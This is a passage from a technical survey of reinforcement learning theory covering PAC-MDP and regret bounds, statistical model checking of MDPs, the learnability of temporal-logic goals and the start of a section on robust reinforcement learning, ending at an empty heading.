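In 2003 Sham Kakade proposed measuring learning by the number of steps at which the agent's current strategy is worse than the optimal one by more than ε. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number is below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions per state A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 1/(1−γ) is the largest possible value.

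E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, was an early algorithm with a polynomial guarantee. It treats a state as known once the agent has tried its actions often enough to estimate the probabilities of their outcomes. If the agent can earn a near-optimal reward within the known states, it does so. Otherwise it tries to reach an unknown state.

R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, does not need this explicit decision. Until the agent has tried an action m times in a state, R-max gives that action the highest possible value. After m tries, it uses the observed frequencies. The agent always takes the action with the highest value in the resulting model. This approach is called optimism because the agent acts as if whatever it does not know will turn out well.

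Optimism limits the number of mistakes the agent makes. If the agent is unlikely to try an insufficiently tested action in the near future, its model is accurate for nearly everything it is about to do. Its strategy must then be close to optimal, because the agent chose it over alternatives that the model overvalues. If the agent is likely to try such an action, it will probably gain a new sample, and it can gain at most m samples for each of the S × A combinations of state and action. With 100 states, four actions and m = 1,000, the agent has nothing left to test after 400,000 samples.

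Strehl and colleagues also analyse Delayed Q-learning, which does not build a model. It starts from optimistic values and waits for m samples of an action before considering an update. It then replaces the old estimate with the average of the m targets plus a small bonus, but only if this lowers the estimate noticeably. The table gives the number of steps at which each algorithm may be worse than optimal by more than ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

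| Algorithm | Steps that are not near-optimal |
|---|---|
| R-max | S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | SA / ε² |

For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the upper bounds for R-max and Delayed Q-learning are both 4 × 10^10 steps. Doubling the number of states multiplies the R-max bound by four and the Delayed Q-learning bound by two. Halving ε multiplies them by eight and sixteen, respectively. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later gave upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithmic factors.

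These are worst-case figures, and partial knowledge of the environment can reduce them. If each action has only a few possible successors, one factor of S disappears from the bound for R-max. If an engineer also knows upper limits on the value of some actions, R-max can start from these limits instead of 1/(1−γ), and an action whose limit is clearly below the optimal value then no longer adds to the bound.

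### Hoeffding intervals and L1 balls

R-max ignores data about an action until it has m samples. Model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2005, uses the data from the start. It computes a confidence region for each action, which shrinks with every sample, and plans with the most favourable probabilities in that region.

The simplest confidence region for a single probability comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. If an event occurred in a fraction p̂ of n independent trials, its true probability lies within

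c = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of p̂, with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many samples. For δ = 0.05, an interval of ±0.1 takes 185 samples and one of ±0.01 takes 18,445.

An agent that needs many intervals to be correct at once can divide its allowed error probability among them. If each of 100 intervals is wrong with probability at most 0.001, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most 0.1. Because δ appears only inside the logarithm, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 makes each interval only about 1.6 times as wide. The formula assumes that n is fixed in advance, so an agent that recomputes its intervals as data arrives must also divide the allowed error probability among those repeated computations.

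Statistical model checkers, which verify systems from samples, usually compute one interval per transition, as Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) explain in *What Are the Odds?*. MBIE and UCRL2 instead put an L1 ball around the whole distribution. For an action with k possible successors, an inequality by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues gives the radius

d = √(2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / n).

For two successors, d is exactly twice Hoeffding's c, so the two methods give the same region. With more successors, the regions differ. For ten equally frequent successors, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the L1 ball has a radius of 0.14, so the worst case can move 0.07 of the probability from good successors to bad ones. Ten separate Hoeffding intervals, each with an error probability of δ/10, have a half-width of 0.055. The worst case can lower five probabilities and raise the other five by that much,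 which moves 0.27. The ball is tighter here because it limits the total error across successors, but its radius still grows with the number of successors.

### UCRL2 step by step

UCRL2 applies the same kind of optimism to undiscounted average reward over an endless run. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) measure UCRL2's performance by its regret, which is T times the best achievable average reward minus the reward the agent collects in T steps. Regret therefore includes the reward the agent loses while it is still learning.

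The algorithm works in phases.

1. For each state and action, it computes the average reward and the frequency of each next state from all data so far.
2. It puts an interval around each average reward and an L1 ball around each distribution. The radius of the ball is √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N), where t is the current step and N the number of times the agent has tried the action.
3. It computes a strategy that is nearly optimal in the most favourable model within these limits. The method is robust value iteration with a maximum in place of the inner minimum.
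4. The agent follows this strategy until it has tried some action as often during the phase as in all earlier phases together. A new phase then begins.

Step 3 reverses the worst-case calculation for L1 sets by moving probability equal to half the radius from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. In the earlier example with next states worth 0, 5 and 10, this raises the expected value from 5 to 7 instead of lowering it to 3.

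The rule in step 4 keeps the number of phases small. With ten states and four actions, a run of a million steps has at most about 700 phases, so the agent rarely has to recompute its strategy.

The regret bound depends on the diameter D, the average number of steps the fastest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. If the true model is within the limits, the reward predicted by the optimistic model is at least what the best strategy can actually earn, apart from a small computing error. The agent's loss is then at most the amount by which the model overestimates the reward of the agent's strategy. For an action tried N times, the error in the distribution is proportional to √(S/N). The values of two states differ by at most D, because the agent can move from the worse state to the better one in an average of at most D steps and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step.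 Each use of the action therefore adds at most about D√(S/N) to the loss. The sum over all actions is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly among them, and is then about DS√(AT).

With all constants, Jaksch and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

34 DS √(AT ln(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero as T grows, but slowly. Regret can never exceed T, and for ten states, four actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls below T only after about 1.1 billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is an environment in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 √(DSAT). By comparison, the guarantees for E3 and R-max translate into regret that grows at best with T^(2/3), as against √T for UCRL2.

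### Where the bounds stand in 2026

An algorithm is minimax-optimal if its worst-case regret grows at the same rate as the lower bound. UCRL2's regret bound is larger than this by a factor of √(DS). For average reward, Zihan Zhang and Xiangyang Ji matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors in 2019, but their algorithm had no efficient implementation. It also required the bias span as an input, which is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states and is at most D. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, removed both limitations.

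However, their regret reaches the optimal rate only after a very long initial period. According to Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, this burn-in is proportional to the tenth power of the span times S^40 A^20. With ten states, four actions and a span of 10, that is about 10^62 steps. Their algorithm reduces it to 400,000 steps, or 40,000 if the agent knows the span. All three figures leave out constants and logarithms. They also prove that if the agent does not know the span, the part of the regret that matters early on must grow with the square of the span. In deterministic environments, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with T.

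In the episodic setting, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, starting afresh after every episode. The transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. The lower bound on regret is proportional to √(H³SAK). UCBVI, which Mohammad Azar and colleagues published in 2017, matched this up to logarithmic factors by adding a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions. It needed at least S³AH³ episodes to do so, or 32 million for ten states, four actions and H = 20. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed this burn-in, again up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm finds a strategy within ε of the optimum after about SAH³/ε² episodes. In the same example, that is 320,000 episodes for ε = 1, where the highest possible total reward per episode is 20.

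*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) removed the logarithmic factors from the main term. UCBVI's bonus has to keep every estimate above the true value in all K episodes at once, and this safety margin adds the logarithm. The new algorithm reduces the bonus faster as an action's count rises and lets some estimates fall below the true value. The proof then bounds how much regret these underestimates add on average. So the best known guarantee comes from an agent that is not always optimistic. The bound on expected regret also has a second term, H³S²A(ln K)², which dominates at first. In the example with ten states, this term is larger for about 30 trillion episodes, ignoring constants, so the 2023 bound is still better for realistic amounts of data.

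| Setting | Lower bound on regret | Best upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| K episodes of H steps | √(H³SAK) | Equal for large K; equal up to logarithms for every K |
| Average reward over T steps | √(DSAT) | Equal up to logarithms after a burn-in, with the span in place of D |
| Discounted reward over T steps | √(SAT/(1−γ)) | Equal up to logarithms after a burn-in |

*Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a variant of Q-learning that also has near-optimal regret in the episodic setting. It stores a number for each state, action and step instead of a full model. For 1,000 states, four actions and H = 20, that is 80,000 numbers, compared with up to 80 million for a full model.

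### One data set, three choices

Optimism suits an agent that will keep learning, but an agent that has to act on the data it already has may use the same intervals pessimistically.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route or a short one. The long route has succeeded 700 times in 1,000 and the short one 8 times in 10. The robot does not know the true success rates, which are 0.70 for the long route and 0.65 for the short one. The short route's lucky start is not unusual, since a route with a true rate of 0.65 succeeds at least 8 times in 10 about 26 per cent of the time.

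The robot allows a total error probability of 0.1 and splits it equally between the two routes. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula gives c = 0.043 for the long route's 1,000 trials and c = 0.429 for the short route's ten. The intervals are therefore [0.657, 0.743] for the long route and [0.371, 1] for the short one, whose upper limit is reduced from 1.229 to 1.

| Rule | Long route | Short route | Choice | True success rate |
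|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.700 | 0.800 | Short | 0.65 |
| Optimism (upper limit) | 0.743 | 1 | Short | 0.65 |
| Pessimism (lower limit) | 0.657 | 0.371 | Long | 0.70 |

A robot that relies on the point estimates picks the short route and expects to succeed 80 per cent of the time, but it will actually succeed 65 per cent of the time. If it keeps updating its estimates, it will probably notice the error after a few dozen runs. But if the short route were really the better one and had failed in six of its first ten runs, the robot would go on using the long route and never discover its mistake.

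The optimistic robot also picks the short route, but because it could still be excellent. Each run narrows the interval. If the observed rate settles at 0.65, the upper limit falls below 0.743 after about 214 runs in total, and the robot switches to the long route. The 204 extra runs cost it about ten deliveries compared with using the long route throughout. In return, it would have found out if the short route had been better. (Intervals that stay valid under repeated checking are wider, so in practice the switch would come later.)

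The pessimistic robot picks the long route, with a guaranteed success rate of at least 0.657. This bound holds with probability at least 0.9, however good or bad the short route is. Robust value iteration makes this kind of choice in every state. The drawback is that the robot learns nothing more about the short route. Even if the short route's true rate were 0.9, the robot would keep using the long one forever and lose a fifth of its deliveries.

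Which rule is better therefore depends on what the robot has to do next. If it will make thousands of deliveries and a failure does little harm, losing ten deliveries to test the short route is acceptable. If it has to make a single important delivery, it cannot use what it learns about the short route afterwards, so the lower limit matters most. The lower limit also matters most when the agent has only a fixed data set. Zhang and colleagues report that a pessimistic, model-based algorithm is minimax-optimal in that case, for any amount of data.

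### Harm during learning and changes afterwards

PAC-MDP and regret both measure how efficiently an agent learns, but neither prevents it from doing damage while it learns. Strehl and colleagues state that they limit neither when the agent acts poorly nor how poorly it acts. In the 204 extra runs on the short route, the optimistic robot fails about 71 times. The guarantee holds whether a failure means a late parcel, which may be acceptable, or a fall down the stairs, which is not.

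Irreversible mistakes show this most clearly. Suppose the robot falls into a pit it can never escape. PAC-MDP compares its strategy with the best one from its current state. Inside the pit all actions are equally useless, so the robot counts as acting optimally from then on, and the fall adds very little to its number of mistakes. Regret compares the robot with one that never fell in, so it keeps growing with every step. But the regret bound for UCRL2 requires a finite diameter, which an environment with such a pit does not have, so the bound does not apply.

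The guarantees also assume a fixed environment. Suppose the success rate of the long route drops from 0.70 to 0.50 after the first 1,000 runs. A robot that averages over all its data needs about 333 further runs on that route before its estimate falls below 0.65. R-max would never update its estimate, because it uses only the first m samples of each action.

Jaksch and colleagues adapt UCRL2 to a limited number of changes by discarding all data at fixed times and starting again. If the environment changes once in a million steps, the algorithm restarts about 159 times, at growing intervals. Its regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. The agent must know the maximum number of changes in advance. The bound covers total loss, not performance right after a change.

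Most of these results need a discount factor or a fixed number of steps, because both limit how far ahead an error can matter. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 46 steps away change the value by less than 0.1 in total, so the agent can ignore them. A reachability goal has no such cut-off, so a tiny error in one probability can determine whether the agent ever reaches the goal. Suilen and colleagues note that goals without a time limit are not learnable in the PAC-MDP sense.

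## Goals without a time limit and the limits of sampling, 2014 to 2024

Suppose an agent has to choose one of two levers and keep pulling it until a door opens. The first lever never opens the door. The second opens it with probability p > 0 at each pull. With no limit on the number of pulls, the first lever succeeds with probability 0 and the second with probability 1, however small p is.

Samples may not show the difference. If p is 0.0001 and the agent tries each lever 100 times, it will see only failures about 99 per cent of the time, and will then have to guess. It can do better if it knows a lower limit on every non-zero probability. With a limit of 0.01, a working lever fails n times in a row with probability at most 0.99^n, which falls below 0.01 at n = 459. After 459 failures in a row, the agent can rule out a working lever with 99 per cent confidence. With a limit of 0.0001, it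 needs 46,050 failures. Without a limit, no number of failures is enough, because p could be so small that a working lever would probably have failed every time too.

Discounting removes the problem. If opening the door earns a reward of 1, the working lever has a discounted value of p/(1 − γ(1−p)), which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001. An agent that picks the dead lever by mistake therefore loses only about 0.01, even though discounting does not help it detect rare events.

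### Sampling enters model checking

Statistical model checking verifies a system by simulating it. To estimate how often a network delivers a message within 100 steps, a program can simulate 10,000 runs and count the successes. MDPs make this harder because the program also has to find the best strategy. Goals without a time limit make it harder still, because a run that has not reached the goal may still reach it later.

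In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) presented the first statistical method that handles both difficulties. It adapts Delayed Q-learning. For each action, the algorithm keeps an upper estimate of the probability of success, starting at 1, and a lower estimate, starting at 0. Every simulated run begins in the start state and always takes an action with the highest upper estimate. When the run ends, the algorithm goes back along it and records the estimates of the states that followed each action. Once an action has a fixed number m of records, the algorithm moves its estimates to the recorded averages, with a small safety margin, if this changes them noticeably.

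The algorithm stops when the two estimates for the start state are less than ε apart. The true value then lies between them with probability at least 1 − δ. To choose m, the algorithm needs a lower bound, usually written p_min, on the non-zero transition probabilities, and upper bounds on the number of states and the number of actions per state.

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control with Temporal Logic Constraints*, relied instead on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the system's long-run behaviour settles down. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the mixing time, but the mixing time can grow exponentially with the size of the MDP. An engineer is also unlikely to know the mixing time of a system whose probabilities are unknown.

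### End components

An end component is a set of states and actions in which an agent can stay forever. None of its actions leads out of the set, and the agent can get from any state in the set to any other. End components keep upper bounds too high here, as they do in robust value iteration.

Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two rooms or leave through a door that leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The true value of both rooms is 0.5, but the upper estimate for moving to the other room stays at 1, so a simulated agent that follows the upper estimates can walk back and forth forever.

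As before, merging each end component into one state solves the problem, but a program that can only sample must first infer where the end components are. Brázdil and colleagues let a run continue for 3i³ steps and treat the states and actions that occurred more than i times as an end component. Their worst-case bound determines how large i must be. For a system with 12 states, one action in each and four equally likely successors, an error probability of 0.1 requires a run of about 2 × 10^33 steps. At a billion steps per second, the run would take millions of times the age of the universe.

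Brázdil and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that knows the whole model and uses simulation only to decide which parts to examine. On a network protocol with about 5.5 million states, this version took 4 seconds with its better search rules, while PRISM took 304. Across the benchmarks, it visited about a thousandth of the states on average. These results show that guided simulation can save time on a known model, but they are no evidence that the sampling version, which the team did not run, is practical.

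### Sample, infer, solve, repeat

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger made sampling practical in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. Their algorithm works in rounds. Their main change was to build a partial model from the samples, so that every observation remains useful.

1. It simulates a number of runs from the start state and counts how often each action leads to each next state. In the first round it picks actions at random. Later it picks those with the highest upper bound. A run ends at the goal, or when the algorithm is confident that the run is stuck in an end component.
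2. For each transition it has seen, it subtracts a margin from the observed frequency. The result is a lower limit on the transition's probability. For an action with n samples, the margin is Hoeffding's √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)), where δ′ is the error probability allowed for that transition.
3. It runs value iteration with these lower limits in place of the true probabilities. The limits add up to less than one, so some probability is left over. The lower bound counts this remainder as certain failure and the upper bound counts it as certain success.
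4. During value iteration, it also looks for end components and corrects their upper bounds.
5. If the two bounds for the start state are close enough, it stops. Otherwise it starts a new round and adds the new samples to the old ones.

Suppose an action leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise, and the first five tries give one success and four failures. With δ′ = 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the lower limits are 0 for the goal and 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 for the dead end. The upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal falls from 1 to 0.68, which is still correct because the true probability is 0.5. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05 and the bounds are typically around 0.45 and 0.55. On the same example, the 2014 algorithm would need more than a billion steps before its first update.

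The algorithm must divide its total error probability δ among many limits. It gives half of δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds δ. Within a round, it divides that round's share equally among all transitions that could exist. No action can have more than 1/p_min successors, so with 1,000 actions and p_min = 0.01 there are at most 100,000 transitions. For δ = 0.1, each transition in the first round gets 0.05/100,000 = 5 × 10^−7. Many later methods skip the division between rounds, a statistical flaw that researchers corrected only recently.

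Checking for an end component uses the same calculation as the dead lever. If an action could leave a set of states, each try would do so with probability at least p_min. For δ′ = 5 × 10^−7 and p_min = 0.01, the algorithm needs 1,444 tries without an exit before it accepts that the action stays inside. It counts tries across all runs, so a single run does not have to contain all 1,444. Once every staying action has passed this test, the algorithm lowers the upper bound of each state in the set to the highest upper bound among the actions that leave the set. If no action leaves and the goal is not inside, the upper bound becomes 0.

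In the two rooms, this reduces the upper bound to that of the door, and further samples of the door lower it towards 0.5. Overlooking an exit could wrongly reduce the upper bound to 0 in a state whose true value is 1.

A user can stop the algorithm at any time and take the latest bounds, which are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. These bounds may be far apart, or even still 0 and 1. Ashok and colleagues also prove that some schedule of simulations reaches any chosen precision, but the schedule in their proof is far too long to run.

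### What the benchmarks cost

Ashok and colleagues tested 16 combinations of models and properties, eleven with MDPs and five with two-player games. They simulated 10,000 runs per round and allowed each test 30 minutes on a single processor core. The table gives the distance between the final bounds for five of the MDPs. In the grey-box setting, the algorithm was also given the number of successors of each action. The last column gives the number of steps that the 2014 algorithm would need before its first update.

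| Model | States | Gap in grey box | Gap in black box | Steps before first update in 2014 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 | 10^338 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 10^1,801 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 | 10^9,947 |
| rabin | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 | 10^110,097 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 | 10^129,430 |

In the grey-box setting, the gap was below 0.01 in 15 of the 16 tests after 30 minutes. In 14 tests, it had fallen below 0.1 within six minutes. In the black-box setting, it fell below 0.1 in only six tests and stayed at 1 in five. In four of those five, the algorithm had not finished its first round of simulations.

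The wlan model, where the true probability of success is 1, shows why knowing the successors helps so much. If all known successors of an action lead to certain success, a grey-box agent can conclude that the action does too, whatever the probabilities are. Because a black-box agent can't draw this conclusion, its lower bound was still only 0.13 after 30 minutes.

The algorithm did not always need to explore the whole model. In the grey-box setting, it explored 7 per cent of the rabin model and 18 per cent of the pacman model. It does worse on systems with large end components that contain rarely visited states, because it must test every staying action in a component often enough. Ashok and colleagues name this as the next bottleneck.

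### Linear temporal logic

Many goals are more complicated than reaching a state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes entire runs by combining logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not" with four operators about time.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X (next) | True at the next step | The light is green at the next step |
| F (eventually) | True at some point | The car reaches the hilltop |
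| G (always) | True at every step | The pole never falls over |
| U (until) | One thing holds until another happens | The gate stays shut until the train has passed |

The operators can be combined. "Eventually always upright" requires a pendulum to swing up and then stay up, and "always eventually at the charger" requires a robot to visit the charger infinitely often. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) gives further examples from robotics, such as going to the charger if the battery is low, or monitoring part of a building while avoiding danger zones.

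Synthesis tools handle LTL with the same product of automaton and MDP as in robust synthesis. A goal such as visiting a state infinitely often is never finished, so a Büchi automaton marks success with accepting transitions rather than a final state. A run satisfies the formula if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. In the product, the agent succeeds if it enters an end component that contains an accepting transition and keeps taking that transition. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching such a component. Brázdil and colleagues used a similar construction to extend their method from reachability to LTL.

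### Which goals an agent can learn from samples

If the agent may switch between the two levers, it can alternate forever and will open the door with probability 1 without ever learning which lever works. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, closed this loophole by making one lever harmful.

In their example, the left lever is good in one environment and bad in the other, and the right lever is the reverse. Pulling either lever usually changes nothing, but with probability p the good lever opens the door and the bad lever locks it permanently. An agent that alternates between the levers now succeeds only about half the time, whereas an agent that knows which lever is good succeeds with probability 1.

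Suppose the agent takes N samples before it settles on a strategy. With probability at least (1−p)^N, every sample leaves the door as it was. The agent then has no information about which environment it is in, so in at least one of them it will choose a poor strategy at least half the time. Its error probability there is at least (1−p)^N/2. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1−p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples if p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. As p approaches zero, the number grows without limit. An algorithm that does not know p can therefore never say in advance how many samples are enough.

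Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every LTL formula whose truth can remain undecided however long a run continues. "Eventually reach the goal" is false on a run that waits forever, but the run could have reached the goal after any finite wait. "Always stay safe" is true on a run that stays safe forever, but an accident could have happened at any time. For each such formula, Yang and colleagues built a pair of environments like those with the levers, in which the agent waits in a loop until a rare event decides whether the run satisfies the formula.

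Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. PAC-learnable here means that the number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, for every possible environment. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "eventually reach the charger" is not. For the learnable formulas, they turn the goal into a reward over a fixed number of steps and apply an existing PAC algorithm.

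The theorem applies to synthesis from samples as much as to RL. Yang and colleagues proved it for algorithms that may sample any action in any state, as in a simulator, and then compute a strategy by any method. An RL agent that can sample only along its own runs is a special case. Estimating intervals and solving the resulting model with a verification tool does not help, because the samples themselves lack the necessary information. Synthesis can avoid the limit only if someone supplies the probabilities, or at least some information about them that the samples do not contain.

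Yang and colleagues also ran several published RL algorithms on such environments. In the lever example, as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal strategy 90 per cent of the time rose steeply.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved a related result for safety in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Suppose a robot can stay in a hall forever or move permanently to a side room. In one building, the hall is safe and the side room catches fire with a small probability at each step. In another building, the side room is safe and the hall can catch fire. The robot avoids fire forever with probability 1 if it stays in the safe place, and with probability 0 if it stays in the other.

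Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to output at most N strategies that are not near-optimal, where N does not depend on the transition probabilities. If fires are rare enough, the robot will probably not see one while the algorithm outputs its first 2N + 1 strategies, so the algorithm behaves the same way in both buildings. No strategy is near-optimal in both, so at least N + 1 of these strategies are not near-optimal in one of the buildings, which contradicts the guarantee.

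This result rules out PAC-MDP guarantees for safety. In the example, raising the risk of fire from zero to any positive number, however small, lowers the value of staying from 1 to 0. With discounted reward, a small change in the probabilities changes the value only a little.

### Turning temporal goals into rewards

Most RL algorithms maximise a reward, so researchers have tried to translate LTL goals into rewards and then use a standard algorithm such as Q-learning, which does not have to store a model. The translation must give the highest reward to the strategy most likely to satisfy the goal, whatever the unknown probabilities are.

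Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at this in 2014. They used a Rabin automaton, which has several pairs of good and bad transitions. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. They defined a separate reward function for each pair that rewards good transitions and penalises bad ones. They claimed that if some strategy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every reward-maximising strategy also does, provided the penalty is high enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

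*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed that this method can miss the optimal strategy because it rewards each pair separately. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot north or south. In the north it can satisfy only the first pair, and in the south only the second. With the right actions, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. But each pair's reward gives it a reason to act correctly in only one of the two places.

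A simpler translation uses a Büchi automaton and gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition. This can fail because it rewards taking accepting transitions more often. Hahn and colleagues compare a strategy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that takes an accepting transition at every step but has a probability of 0.5 of never taking any. The reliable strategy satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.99, however, the reliable strategy has an expected discounted reward of about 10 and the risky one about 50.

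The repair by Hahn and colleagues turns the goal into a reachability goal. After each accepting transition, the modified environment ends the run as a success with probability 1 − λ. A strategy that takes accepting transitions forever eventually ends in success with probability 1, no matter how rare they are. The reliable strategy therefore correctly scores 1 and the gamble 0.5. The construction uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess at the beginning but makes no choices after its first accepting transition. The learner treats the guess as an extra action.

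The repair works only if λ is close enough to 1. Suppose a patrol takes an accepting transition in every round but breaks down for good with probability 0.0001 after each one. It is certain to break down eventually, so its true probability of success is 0. With λ = 0.99, a run in the modified environment ends in success before the breakdown with probability 0.99. With λ = 0.999999, this probability falls to about 0.01. How large λ must be therefore depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. In practice, Alur and colleagues report, users pick a large value and hope that it is enough.

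Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) used two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ₁ and apply the discount factor γ₁, while all other states give no reward and apply a factor γ₂ much closer to 1. Long gaps between accepting states then reduce a strategy's value very little. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, the reliable strategy has a value of about 0.99 and the gamble 0.5. This translation has the same weakness, because the unknown probabilities again determine how close the factors must be to 1.

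Alur and colleagues proved that some of these difficulties are unavoidable, because no discounted reward on the original environment preserves the optimal strategies for reachability under all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Suppose a slow route reaches the goal with probability 0.001 per step and otherwise stays put, while a shortcut reaches it at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the slow route is worth about 0.09 and the shortcut about 0.5, so the agent takes the shortcut even though the slow route eventually succeeds with probability 1. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects this choice, but the error returns if the slow route's probability is 0.00001.

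Long-run average reward works better for simple goals. If the agent earns 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, its expected average reward equals its probability of success. For "infinitely often" goals, no single reward rule based only on the labels in the formula works in every environment, because rarer visits lower the average.

Changing the environment as well, as Hahn and colleagues do, does not restore a PAC guarantee. Alur and colleagues considered translations from safety to discounted reward that take at most one real step for each step in the modified environment, and proved that none can ensure that a nearly optimal strategy for the reward is also nearly optimal for safety. A small error in the probabilities has only a small effect on a discounted reward, but can change the probability of staying safe from 1 to 0.

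### Ways round the limit

The impossibility results assume that the agent knows nothing about the transition probabilities, that the goal has no time limit and that the agent must achieve any precision the user asks for. Dropping any of these conditions can make a guarantee possible.

The simplest change is to set a deadline, but choosing one is difficult because the best strategy can depend on it. A lever that works with probability 0.0001 on each pull opens its door within 1,000 pulls about 10 per cent of the time and within 10,000 pulls about 63 per cent. If the alternative is a door that opens at once with probability 0.5, the lever is the better choice when the deadline is 10,000 pulls but not when it is 1,000.

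An agent can also report whatever bounds its data support, without guaranteeing a chosen precision. Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can run this way for any length of time. If the data are uninformative, the bounds correctly stay at 0 and 1.

Other methods require more knowledge. A user who knows p_min can calculate a sufficient number of samples in advance, as with the 459 failures. This number is very large if p_min is very small, and the guarantee no longer holds if the user sets p_min too high. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2024) instead uses the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a strategy approaches the satisfaction of its goal. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in this time and the other parameters. This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because the recurrence time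 can be arbitrarily long when probabilities are small.

Knowing the possible successors can also make sampling unnecessary. If the agent knows that pulling a lever can open the door and can otherwise only have no effect, it knows without sampling that pulling forever succeeds with probability 1. But it may still need many samples when the result depends on which of several rare events happens first. Suppose a lever opens the door with a probability of two in a million, locks it for good with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise does nothing. The lever's value is 2/3, the share of decisive pulls (those that open or lock the door) that open it. By Hoeffding's formula, estimating this share to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes 185 decisive pulls, or about 62 million pulls in all. If both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, it would take about 62 billion. A grey-box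 agent can therefore eventually reach any precision, but it cannot know in advance how long this will take.

Average-reward translations give no guarantees after a finite number of samples. Alur and colleagues had left open whether a reward with memory could preserve the optimal strategies for every LTL goal if its design could depend on the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can, using a translation that does not need a parameter that depends on unknown probabilities. An agent can then approach the optimal strategy in the limit, but how close it is at any given time remains unknown. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average reward, and combines temporal goals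 with an ordinary reward per step.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) bounds the agent's performance after a finite number of episodes. The algorithm first learns which transitions exist, using a known p_min, and then reduces the LTL goal to reaching some states while avoiding others. The average regret per episode goes to zero. Kueffner and colleagues (2026) still require either the possible successors or a p_min, and note that without one of these, PAC guarantees for reachability without a time limit are impossible in general.

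## Robust reinforcement learning, 2005 to 2026

PAC-MDP and regret bounds assume that the agent acts in the environment that produced its data. But engineers often train an agent in a simulator, because trial and error on a real machine is slow and can break it. No simulator matches the machine's masses, friction and delays exactly, so a strategy that does well in training may fail on the machine. Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap.

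Some RL researchers train the agent against an adversary, or in many randomly varied simulators, and then test whether the strategy still performs well. Others adapt robust dynamic programming to learn from samples, and prove that the strategy's value holds for every model in a set.

### Training against an adversary

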